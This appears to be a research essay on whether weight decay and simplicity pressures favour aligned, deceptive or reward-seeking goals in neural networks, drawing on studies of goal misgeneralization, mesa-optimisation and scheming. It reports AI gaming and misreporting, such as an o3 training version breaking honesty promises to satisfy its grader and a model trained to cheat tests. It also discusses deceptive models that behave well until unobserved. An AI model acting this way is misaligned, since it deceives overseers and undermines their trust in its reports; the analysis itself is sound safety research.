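The two-number example suggests how a low-norm solution's effect can weaken as questions become less like those in training, without an explicit condition. The general adapter responds mostly to what requests for advice have in common. Its shift is 0.92 for a finance question and would be about 0.18 for a question whose shared signal is only 0.2. The adapter needs no extra weight for this gradual decline, only for a sharp boundary between questions that the pretrained model represents similarly, such as those about medicine and finance.

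## Why ranking functions is not ranking goals

In Turner and colleagues' experiment, the general solution, which gives bad advice everywhere, needed a smaller change to the weights than the narrow one. This comparison ranks two patterns of answers, not the goals that might explain them. A model that gives bad advice everywhere might want to harm people, might be playing a villain, or might produce bad answers without aiming at anything. The argument's fifth premise ignores these differences when it treats a ranking of functions as a ranking of goals.

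### Functions, implementations and goals

A function and a goal both differ from an implementation, which is one particular setting of the weights that computes the function.

Agents with the same goal can compute different functions if their beliefs or skills differ. Suppose three players all want the coin in a video game. One looks for it, another assumes it is at the right-hand end and never looks, and a third sees it but can't jump over the lava. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, warn that an agent that keeps failing may lack the ability rather than the goal. They had a language model with 20 billion weights navigate mazes drawn as text. Its moves got worse as the mazes grew and gained walls, but this is little evidence that its goal of reaching the exit had weakened.

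In one version, the maze contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves went toward the key. Those moves could reflect a goal of getting the key or a belief that the key would be needed. To look for such beliefs, the researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a network's internal activations. The probes recovered a coarse map of the maze, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with it. Some of the mistaken moves may therefore have been sensible given an inaccurate map.

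Different goals can also produce the same function. A chess player who wants to win and always picks the best move for winning plays exactly like one who wants to lose but always picks the worst move for losing. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalize this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a policy, the rule that gives an agent's action in every situation, into a reward function g, which describes what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. For any policy and any g, some planner produces that policy from g, such as one that ignores g and always outputs that policy.

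More observation doesn't help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. A preference for short programs doesn't help either. Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the policy unchanged and adds only a few bits, so describing a chess player as trying to win takes about as many bits as describing the same player as trying to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about human preferences, but the construction works for any policy. To rule out that the player is trying to lose, an observer has to assume something about how competent the player is.

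### A part of the network or a pattern in its behaviour

When people say a network has a goal, they may mean either of two things. On the structure account, a goal is a part of the network, such as a stored description of an outcome that other parts use to score possible actions. On the pattern account, a goal is a summary of how the network acts across many situations.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes two philosophical views related to the pattern account. Dispositionalists identify beliefs and desires with tendencies to act, and interpretationists stress how an observer would make sense of those actions. The post *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* takes a similar view of AI. It treats a motivation as a model of input-output behaviour that helps people predict decisions, without claiming that the network contains a mechanism with the same structure.

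The fifth premise is more plausible on the pattern account. If a goal is just a pattern of behaviour over a wide set of inputs, the function on those inputs contains all the facts about the goal, though several descriptions may fit those facts equally well. On the structure account, the function is only evidence about the goal, and two networks with the same function may have different goals.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) find problems with both behavioral and mechanistic accounts of goals. A mouse that runs toward cheese might want that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and there is no general way to decide how specifically to describe its behavior. Examining the mouse's internal mechanisms may not settle the question, because different mechanisms can implement the same goal, and a mouse that has learned to search for something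 yellow can be seeking cheese without representing cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned, but it did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, but their evidence is weak. Sorting points into two clusters barely counts as having a goal, and they acknowledge that the classifier may be at fault. Arghal and colleagues had more success reading activations in a single model, although they mostly recovered beliefs and plans.

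### Same outputs, same cost

Suppose two assistants have the same architecture. The sincere assistant helps people because it wants to. The strategic assistant wants something else, and helps because it expects people's trust to be useful later. Let Ω contain every input that either could receive, and suppose that no input leads the strategic assistant to conclude that it is time to stop helping. The two then give identical outputs on all of Ω.

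Weight decay cannot tell them apart by representation cost:

1. The representation cost R(f; Ω) is a minimum over every implementation of f on Ω, whatever motive it contains.
2. The two assistants have the same outputs on Ω, so exactly the same settings of the weights compute the sincere assistant's function and the strategic assistant's function.
3. The smallest norm in that set is a single number, so both functions have the same representation cost.

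Jacot's definition makes this true for any architecture and any Ω. For example, suppose a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases must output x for every positive input x. A single unit can do this with a norm of 2. Another network might compute 2x with one unit and subtract x with a second, for a norm of 4 + 2 = 6. This second network resembles an agent that wants twice as much and holds itself back. The function's representation cost is still 2, because 6 is only the norm of this implementation.

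#### Telling them apart with further inputs

If the strategic assistant would act differently on some input outside Ω, adding that input to Ω makes the two functions different, and the weight norms needed to implement them can differ too. In the small network, a second input z that is zero throughout Ω might switch off the subtraction when z is positive. The restrained network would then output more than x.

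Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) face this problem with real models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, where they try to determine whether a model does what its developers intend or what it believes its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) will reward. The two motives produce identical behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. Telling the model in the prompt that the grader prefers something else is an unreliable way to distinguish them, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise that it is being tested.

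They therefore fine-tuned the model to change its beliefs. One copy learned from synthetic documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy learned the reverse. The models came from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In a coding task, a late version broke an explicit promise to be honest 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

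Fine-tuning changes a network's weights rather than its inputs. Two networks could in principle give the same output on every possible input and still diverge after identical fine-tuning, because it would act on different mechanisms. Someone who holds the structure account could count that as a difference in goals, even though the networks computed the same function before fine-tuning and so had the same representation cost.

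#### Extra machinery

Weight decay can also distinguish the assistants if one motive requires a larger weight norm. Suppose a network needs a norm of at least 40 to implement the shared function with a sincere motive, 43 with a strategic motive and 38 with neither. The strategic assistant has to calculate what trust will bring it before it helps, which might account for the extra 3. But R(f; Ω) is the smallest of these, 38, so training that found the minimum would produce a network with neither motive. That network might be a large collection of learned responses in which nothing represents an outcome to aim for.

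Nobody can compute these three numbers for a real model. That would require a test for whether a given setting of the weights contains a sincere motive, which is the question the norm was supposed to help answer.

The simpler implementation may not be the intended one, either. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers a model that seeks reward in training only as a means to some later end. The post suggests that the model would be simpler without the circuitry that stops it from pursuing reward in situations that never arise in training, and that losing this circuitry would make it a plain reward-seeker. The post is about simplicity in general, but weight decay also removes circuitry that no training input uses.

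Circuitry that the model does use is harder to remove. If the strategic assistant's helpful answers depend on its calculations about trust, weakening those calculations makes the answers worse, and the gradient restores the calculations. Before they could be removed, the model would have to develop a more direct way to produce the same answers.

Networks can make this sort of exchange. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and much later switches to a rule that works on new ones. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah et al., 2023) attributes the switch to competition between two circuits, or internal mechanisms, that both fit the training data. The memorising circuit forms quickly, but the general circuit produces equally confident answers with a lower weight norm, so weight decay gradually favours it. Memorising requires a higher weight norm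 as the dataset grows, while the norm required by the general rule stays the same. The paper therefore predicts that a network that has learned the general rule will return to memorising if trained further on a small enough dataset, and its experiments confirmed this.

*When Data Falls Short* (2025) disputes part of this explanation. On similar arithmetic tasks, its networks learned general solutions without weight decay while their norm kept rising, so weight decay isn't necessary for the switch to a general solution. The rising norm doesn't show that the general circuit needs more weight for the same confidence, however, because cross-entropy alone keeps increasing the weights. In either case, the two circuits give different answers on new inputs and neither needs a goal to do arithmetic, so these experiments don't test whether weight decay can replace one motive with another when the behaviour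 is the same everywhere.

### Putting a price on a goal

One might still try to give goals a cost of their own by going through the functions that they produce. Let A(G) be the set of functions that a competent agent with goal G might compute, given various beliefs and skills. A natural definition is

C(G) = the minimum of R(f; Ω) over all f in A(G) that fit the training data.

As before, Ω has to include inputs outside the training set. Suppose three functions qualify for each of two goals.

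| | Costs of the three functions | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A | 10, 14, 15 | 10 | 13 |
| Goal B | 11, 11, 11 | 11 | 11 |

Goal A has the lower minimum weight norm R, but goal B has the lower average. The minimum is the right rule if training always finds the function with the lowest norm. If training ends at one of several functions with fairly low norms, depending on chance, the other functions matter too. A compromise is to give each function a score of e^(−cR) and add up the scores for each goal, so that functions with lower norms count for more. Goal B then has the higher total if c is below about 1.08, and goal A does if c is above it.

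The ranking also depends on how finely one divides the functions. If goal A's lowest-norm function is split into ten variants that differ only on some trivial input, each with norm 10, the average norm for goal A falls from 13 to 10.75, and goal A then has the lower norm by both rules.

"Competent" also needs a definition. Suppose the function that needs a weight norm of 10 belongs to an agent that pursues A but falls into the lava in a tenth of new levels. A stricter standard of competence excludes it and raises goal A's minimum to 14, above goal B's. Without any standard, every function belongs to every goal's set by Armstrong and Mindermann's result, so all goals have the same minimum. Even with a sensible standard, one function may belong to both goals' sets, and if it has the lowest norm in each, the goals tie.

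Arguments that count possible goals, rather than compare their weight norms, also require a list of goals. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* disputes the inference that AI systems will probably scheme because many possible goals would lead them to do so. Belrose, one of its authors, explained in a comment that the essay also disputes "goal realism", roughly the idea that goals exist as distinct things inside a network, because that idea is the most plausible way to save the counting argument. Someone who rejects goal realism can still rank functions by weight norm, but has no separate goals to rank.

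#### Shared parts

We can't compare agents by the weight norms of their goals alone, because an agent's norm doesn't split into one part for its goal and another for its world model, which predicts what will happen. Different parts of a network can share units. Suppose a ReLU unit detects walls, with input weights of length 1, and two parts of the network each use its output with a weight of 1. After balancing the input and output weights, the unit adds 2 × 1 × √2, or about 2.83, to the squared norm. Two separate detectors would add 4. If one part already has a detector, the other therefore adds only about 0.83 by sharing it, compared with 2 for a detector of its own.

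How much a goal adds to the weight norm depends on what else the network has to do. Suppose an agent in a video game needs a norm of 20 for moving and dodging, and another 6 for recognising coins. An agent that always runs to the right needs 20, and one that seeks coins needs about 26. If the task also requires the agent to report how many coins are on the screen, both need the coin detector, and most of the difference disappears. Weight decay acts on the whole configuration of weights, but according to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, arguments about simplicity have usually considered the goal in isolation.

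### Which goal did the game agents learn?

The agent that ran past the coin comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which calls the objective an agent appears to pursue its behavioural objective. In the game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The coin was beside a wall at the right-hand end during training, but the researchers placed it at random for the tests.

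Counting how often an agent gets the coin is a poor way to identify its goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, a similar agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The coin is often on the way, and the small difference may come from learning to avoid monsters and lava.

"Go to the end of the level" is also only one description of what the agent learned. It could have learned to move right or to reach the wall, which produce the same behavior as long as the wall is solid. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent passed through and kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

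Their training method also used a critic, a component that estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that acts. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. On the structure account, the critic's estimate is a natural place to look for a goal, and it suggests that the goal is to reach the wall, while the behaviour suggests that the goal is to move right.

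Moving right may not be a goal at all, since a rule such as "press right and jump over obstacles" would produce the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues propose a test that compares how well a path fits an agent pursuing some reward with how well it fits a device following a fixed rule. In a small grid, the test gave a probability above 99.9 percent that a policy heading for the goal's old location was an agent, and about 7 percent for a policy that had memorised a route and got lost from a new starting point. But they considered only grid squares as possible goals. They acknowledge that in larger environments it is hard to choose a useful list of possible goals, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable.

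#### Keys and chests

Another of their games separates goals from beliefs even less clearly. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in testing, where the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's objective as collecting keys. An agent that wanted open chests, but believed that keys were always scarce, would also gather every key. Their agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. That behaviour fits a desire for keys better, although the agent may have mistaken the display for part of the maze. A ranking of functions by norm would not distinguish between any of these agents if they made the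 same moves.

#### Colour or shape

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, so colour seemed to influence its choice more than shape did.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most preferred the gem, as before. When the line was green, many preferred the line, so they seemed to choose by shape.

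The explanation is that the agents receive each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green. An agent that had learned to find the yellow line through the red channel could detect the gem but not the green line, while one that used the green channel could detect both. The same arbitrary choice of channel could therefore produce what looked like a preference for colour in one test and for shape in another.

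That choice explains much, but not all, of the behaviour. With plain black backgrounds, an agent's preference between a green and a red line accounted for 56 percent of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

The agents differed only in their random seed, which set their starting weights and training levels. If the lowest-norm solution had determined what they learned, they should have learned nearly the same thing. On a black background, the yellow line is equally strong in the red and green channels, so the lowest-norm single detector would use both, just as the lowest-norm rule for cows used both shape and background. Many agents showed no strong preference between red and green lines, but others clearly favoured one.

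Nobody measured these agents' weight norms, so several solutions might have had equally low norms, or training might have stopped before reaching the solution with the lowest norm. Of another 512 agents that learned to find a white line, exactly one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

More varied training can rule out some candidate goals. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last 20 percent of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. The rule "run to the end" doesn't fit these levels, so they change which functions fit the data. But an agent that reliably finds the coin could still be looking for anything round and yellow, and training it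 on more coins of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

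## Arguments about which goals are cheap to represent

Some researchers argue directly that certain goals take less to represent than others, which a ranking of functions by weight norm doesn't show. They usually imagine a model with a representation of the world, a way of planning and a goal, and ask how much the goal adds in bits, number of weights or computing time. These measures must be linked to weight norm before the arguments apply to weight decay.

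### The complexity of human values

According to one familiar argument, human values are so complicated that a full description of them would be very long, whereas a crude proxy such as "win approval" is short. If a model has to store the objective it pursues, the proxy takes less space, so any pressure to store less favours it.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, estimates an upper limit on how many weights a model could save by having a simpler goal. OpenAI's GPT-4 seems able to represent concepts like honesty and helpfulness, along with everything else it knows, in roughly a trillion weights. If 1 percent of those weights represent concepts as complex as honesty, and there are at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes about a million weights at most. Replacing honesty with a goal that needs only one weight would save at most about a millionth of the network's weights.

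Even this overstates the saving in weights, because a capable model needs the concept of honesty whether or not honesty is one of its goals. The comparison should count only the weights needed to make a concept guide behaviour once the model already has it, and Carlsmith thinks this number may be extremely small. A model that understands both pleasure and wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty, may need no more weights to pursue one than the other, even though pleasure is arguably the simpler concept.

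Carlsmith counts weights, whereas weight norm depends on the sum of their squares. A million weights of 0.02 add 400 to that sum, as does a single weight of 20. The weight norm needed to refer to a concept depends on how strongly the network represents it, as with features in the input, and not on how complicated the concept is. So the reply to the argument also works for weight norm, but the goals that need the least norm are those the model represents most strongly, which need not have short definitions.

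### Storing an objective or pointing to it

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, had already distinguished storing an objective from referring to it. They use the term mesa-optimiser for a trained network that searches for plans that score well on its own objective. Training selects such a network by its behaviour, not its objective. A network that performs perfectly in training might store the training objective in its weights (internal alignment). It might instead store a pointer to the part of its world model that represents the objective (corrigible alignment). Or it might have a different objective and pursue the training objective only so that training doesn't modify it (deceptive alignment).

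Hubinger and colleagues compare these networks by description length and computing time. An internally aligned network has to contain a full description of the objective, while the other two can work out parts of it from their inputs each time they run. In human evolution, for example, people would have needed an innate model of DNA to care directly about spreading their genes, because nothing early humans could see or feel revealed it. Food and pain are closely tied to the senses, so caring about them takes a much shorter description.

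Ranking by computing time gives a different order. Internal alignment is fastest because the network doesn't have to work out what training rewards. But pressure for speed can also favour a proxy over the training objective. A child who cared only about reproduction would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces the chance of having children twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain can skip that calculation.

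The paper lists penalties on a network's weights as one source of a bias toward simplicity, but it doesn't calculate or measure any norms. Part of its argument also applies to weight norm. Two parts of a network can reduce weight norm by sharing a detector, so pointing to an existing concept should need less norm than storing a second copy. This is true of both corrigible and deceptive networks, so it doesn't favour either.

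A pointer must also have the right target. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger compares a corrigibly aligned model to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually but not always its mother. A model could similarly point to whatever a certain person says, or to whatever a certain computer has stored. Using a pointer can therefore replace the difficulty of encoding human values with the difficulty of picking out the right concept among many similar ones. If a model represents "what people approve of" more strongly than "what is good for people", the pointer to the proxy has the lower norm.

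More varied training can correct a bad pointer. Hubinger and colleagues say that for every objective easier to reach than the intended one, training must include a situation where the two conflict and the network does better by following the intended one. If "easier to reach" means having a shorter description, the task grows quickly as the intended objective's description gets longer, since there are about a million possible descriptions shorter than 20 bits and about a trillion shorter than 40. But one situation can rule out many objectives, so the number of situations needed may grow much more slowly.

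### A simple goal and a reason to behave

Hubinger then argues in his talk that deceptive models are the simplest. He assumes training so varied that every model that does well fully understands what its designers want. These models all need much the same world model and planning ability, so they differ mainly in their goals. An internally aligned model has to encode the whole training objective, and a corrigible one needs an accurate pointer to it. A deceptive model can have any long-term goal, such as collecting paperclips, because it can work out that behaving well now will help it later. Its goal doesn't get longer as the training objective gets more complicated, so once the objective is complicated enough, the deceptive model has the shortest description of the three.

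One objection is that the deceptive model also has to find the training objective, since it pursues that objective during training. Suppose a pointer to the training objective takes 30 bits and the simplest long-term goal takes 5. If the deceptive model can infer the training objective from its general knowledge, it needs 25 fewer bits than the corrigible model. If it has to store the pointer in its world model, it needs 35 bits, and the corrigible model is simpler.

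Carlsmith adds that a schemer, a model that behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, has to reason about the value of reward and about when to stop cooperating, which could take extra weights. Hubinger answers that such reasoning takes more computation but not a longer description, because the model does it again each time it runs.

That answer is weaker for weight norm because a standard transformer doesn't loop. It passes each word through a fixed number of layers, and a longer chain of reasoning within one pass may need extra weights in those layers. Models that write out their reasoning can reuse the same weights from word to word, which reduces the need for extra weights.

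Hubinger agrees that selecting for speed disfavours deceptive models, but doesn't expect this to prevent them. Selecting for speed also seems to produce models that generalise badly. In one set of translation experiments, the smallest models that could fit the training data did worst on new text. Developers who want capable models would therefore move away from selecting for speed.

None of this establishes a difference in weight norm. The three kinds of model behave identically in training, so by the argument in the previous section, the minimum weight norm needed to produce their shared outputs is the same for all three. Musat's theorem can't be used to convert a 25-bit gap into a gap in norm either, because it concerns a special architecture and is accurate only for extremely long programs.

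### How many bits are at stake?

The talk does not settle the size of the gap between deceptive and aligned models. Hubinger suggests that developers might overcome a 10-bit advantage with a modest change to training, but that a 10,000-bit advantage might require a fundamental redesign.

Carlsmith makes a rough estimate for a model with 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a thousand trillion, that could serve as goals. Each concept can have its own 50-bit label, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits per concept on average. If the simplest suitable non-scheming goal has a label of about average length, and each bit takes one weight, a schemer's simpler goal saves at most 50 weights, or one twenty-billionth of a network with a trillion weights.

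A 50-bit advantage is negligible as a share of the network, but how much it matters depends on how training selects goals. If each extra bit halved the chance of a goal, as in some idealised theories of learning, the simpler goal would be about a thousand trillion times as likely.

The answer is different under weight decay. Fifty weights of 0.02 add 0.02 to the squared norm, so if the penalty is λ/2 times the squared norm and λ = 0.1, they add 0.001 to the penalised loss. A goal that didn't need these weights would lose its advantage if it raised the average training loss by more than 0.001. Fifty weights of 1 would add 2.5, which is enormous for a language model. The estimate of 50 bits therefore can't be converted into a norm without knowing how large the weights have to be.

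Carlsmith also doubts that "simplicity" has one clear meaning. It can mean the length of the program needed to rewrite the network's algorithm as code, a length that depends on the programming language, or the number of weights the algorithm uses. Some people call a hypothesis simpler if it was more probable to begin with, which makes the claim that simpler models are more likely true by definition. Carlsmith mostly uses the number of weights, because the number available in training is limited.

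A strong preference for simple goals would also have an odd consequence. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, and the path of training didn't matter, we should expect schemers with that goal even if their training had focused on gold coins. Carlsmith is sceptical of this prediction. Concepts that matter during training might be easier to turn into goals. Weight norm gives some support to this idea, because training tends to strengthen the signals that a model uses often. But the intended objective and reward are among those concepts, so they would also be easier to turn into goals.

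### Would weight decay corrupt an aligned model?

In forum discussions, some people have argued that if weight decay simplifies whatever it can without raising the training loss, a model that starts out aligned won't stay aligned. Weight decay would gradually replace its goal with a simpler proxy, unless the model noticed and got someone to freeze the relevant weights. A deceptive model's goal would drift for the same reason.

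This can happen in a linear classifier. In the earlier example, the core feature has strength 1 and the proxy has strength 3. Suppose the classifier starts with all its weight on the core feature. Nothing in the training data keeps it there, so as long as the loss holds the margin at 1, weight decay moves the weights from (1, 0) toward the lowest-norm blend, (0.1, 0.3). After about 27,000 steps at λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0003, the classifier starts to follow the proxy when the two features disagree.

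The same process can also improve a classifier. If the proxy has a strength of only ⅓, a classifier that starts with all its weight on the proxy moves toward a weight of 0.9 on the core feature and 0.3 on the proxy, and comes to follow the core feature. So the argument assumes that the proxy needs less weight norm, which a short description does not guarantee.

The argument also assumes that both goals fit the training data equally well. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* describes an agent trained to reach cheese that was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the maze in the rest. The agent first learned to move up and left at random, then to head for the corner and pick up the cheese on the way if possible, and finally to go directly to the cheese. The policy's complexity rose as its performance improved. This measure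 of complexity comes from singular learning theory and isn't weight norm, but the example shows how rewards that distinguish two goals can outweigh a preference for the simpler one.

A third assumption is that training can reach the lower-norm solution by small steps. Suppose that each rule's output is a product of three weights, one in each layer. The weights for the intended rule are all 1, and those for the proxy are all 0.01. If the proxy's signal is three times as strong, the proxy alone would need a norm of 1.44, compared with 3 for the intended rule. But when the gradient on the intended rule's weights balances weight decay of strength λ, the gradient pushes each proxy weight up by only 0.0003λ, while decay pulls it down by 0.01λ. The proxy weights therefore shrink toward zero, even though switching to the proxy would roughly halve the norm.

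The forum argument draws on grokking, in which the network already has a working general rule by the time weight decay removes its memorised answers. An aligned model with no working proxy has nothing to switch to in this way. The argument is much stronger if the model has learned both objectives, as it might have if it learned a proxy earlier in training.

### Translating or predicting the human

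The same question about pointers arises for the reporter in the Alignment Research Center's diamond thought experiment. The reporter could translate the information in the first network or predict what a human would believe, and either strategy can be the simpler one.

To translate, the reporter needs a dictionary from the first network's concepts to human ones. If the first network has a single signal for "the diamond is in the room", one entry is enough. If it tracks only atoms, or things people have no words for, the dictionary could be enormous. To predict the human's belief, the reporter needs a model of how people interpret what they see. That model would be complex to build from scratch, but the reporter would have to add little if the first network already contains one, perhaps because it has to predict what people will do. So translation is likely to be simpler than prediction if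 the first network uses human concepts and contains little information about human observers, and prediction is likely to be simpler in the opposite case.

Taking computing time into account can change how the two goals rank. A translator can read off a conclusion that the first network has already reached, while a reporter that imitates human judgement may have to work through the evidence again as a person would. But translation could be slower if it requires a long search through unfamiliar concepts.

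These comparisons concern description length and speed. For weight norm, suppose the reporter is a linear classifier that reads two signals from the first network, one for the truth and one for what the human believes. In training, the human is always right, so the signals agree. If the truth signal has strength 2 and the belief signal has strength 1, the lowest-norm reporter takes 80 percent of its margin from the truth. When the human is later fooled, the reporter still gives the true answer, though its margin falls from 1 to 0.6. If the strengths are swapped, it gives the human's mistaken answer. Researchers could estimate these strengths in a real model by using questions whose answers they know but most people don't.

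### Counting goals

Some arguments that models are likely to scheme rely on counting goals rather than measuring them. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes their general form as the claim that if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Applied to scheming, the argument is that a great many goals could lead a model to scheme, but only a few would make it sincerely behave well.

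Belrose and Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. A network trained on 992 problems in four-digit addition has seen a tiny fraction of the 100 million possible problems. Nearly all the functions that fit those 992 answers get most of the others wrong, so by the same reasoning the network should fail on new problems, but in the experiment they cite it generalised.

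Networks usually generalize well even though they can represent functions that don't. Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to fit their training data almost perfectly while doing no better than chance on new examples. These networks were often close in weight space to an ordinary network that was 98.5 percent accurate. Belrose and Pope conclude that it is a mistake to treat all the possible outcomes as equally likely, especially since the result depends on how one divides them up.

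Several commenters replied that a sensible count gives simple functions more weight, because more networks compute them. Suppose every program is 100 bits long. A rule that takes 10 bits leaves 90 free to vary, and a rule that takes 40 leaves 60, so about a billion times as many programs follow the shorter rule. This count correctly predicts that networks generalise. But the argument then depends on simplicity, and it supports scheming only if the simplest goals that fit the training data are the wrong ones.

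Ranking functions by how many networks implement them can still differ from ranking them by norm, because a solution with a higher norm can be more common if it leaves more of its weights free. If every weight is drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising a solution's squared norm by 2 makes it about 2.7 times less probable. Requiring one more weight to lie within 0.01 of zero adds almost nothing to the norm but makes the solution about 125 times less probable.

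#### Is scheming like memorising?

Belrose and Pope similarly parody the simplicity argument. In their parody, a network that memorises its training data should be simpler than one that generalises, because it can do something trivial on all other inputs, such as always giving the same output. But the memorising network must also store the training answers. Writing down 992 sums takes about 14,000 bits, far more than a short program for addition.

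A schemer doesn't need such a table because, as one commenter pointed out, almost any long-term goal gives a sufficiently capable model a reason to answer correctly in training. The commenter thought the CoinRun agents were far from capable of this, and that it was perhaps a poor description of current language models too. The comparison with memorising therefore works best for models that can't yet plan in this way.

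Belrose and Pope also question whether an objective stored inside a model would determine what it does. They imagine a hospital system that generates many treatment plans with a language model and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it might pick one in which staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. It wouldn't blackmail the hospital's administrators into cancelling all surgery, because the classifier wouldn't rate such plans as especially safe. If they are right, a model with a short internal objective won't necessarily pursue it in creative ways.

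Belrose and Pope's most relevant point for weight norm is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it detects a subtle sign that it can succeed. Such a steep change does need large weights if the sign is faint, but if earlier layers already represent "nobody is watching" as a strong signal, the final switch needs little extra norm. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at 0.1 percent or less, but they don't calculate the weight norm of a scheming or a non-scheming model.

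### One strategy for many environments

A model trained by reinforcement learning on many tasks could learn a separate trick for each one, or it could learn to work out what its grader rewards and then do that. Højmark and colleagues expect further training to favour the second strategy because it scores well in many environments. Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioural selection model, discussed in the previous section, likewise predicts motivations partly from how well the resulting behaviour does in training.

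*Physics of RL* explores the idea in a mathematical toy model, where more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if it is very improbable at the start. The variety required increases as the initial probability falls, roughly following a power law. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The measurements are meant to help researchers test the mostly qualitative arguments made so far about such changes.

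Højmark and colleagues tested for the trend in OpenAI's o3. Besides the experiment on broken promises, they gave the model opposite beliefs about which coding style its grader preferred and measured how much its behaviour shifted to match. Its tendency to side with the grader over users or developers, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, rose during training, while its preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. In a separate test, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

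The trend may not be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but did not find the effect.

These studies measure behaviour and how common it becomes, not bits or weight norm. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether the grader's approval is its final goal or only a means to another goal, so their test doesn't distinguish between the two.

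A preference for low weight norm could favour a general strategy, such as reward-seeking, over a separate trick for each environment. Suppose that each trick needs a norm of 2, while the general strategy needs 30 plus another 0.5 for each environment. The general strategy has the lower norm once there are more than 20 environments. But "do what the developers intend" is also a general strategy, and it could share its parts across environments just as well. If so, having many environments would not by itself favour reward-seeking over the intended objective.

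The grader's mistakes can lead training to favor a proxy objective over the intended one, because a model that predicts those mistakes earns more reward than one that follows the developers' intentions. Faulty labels had the same effect on the diamond reporter.
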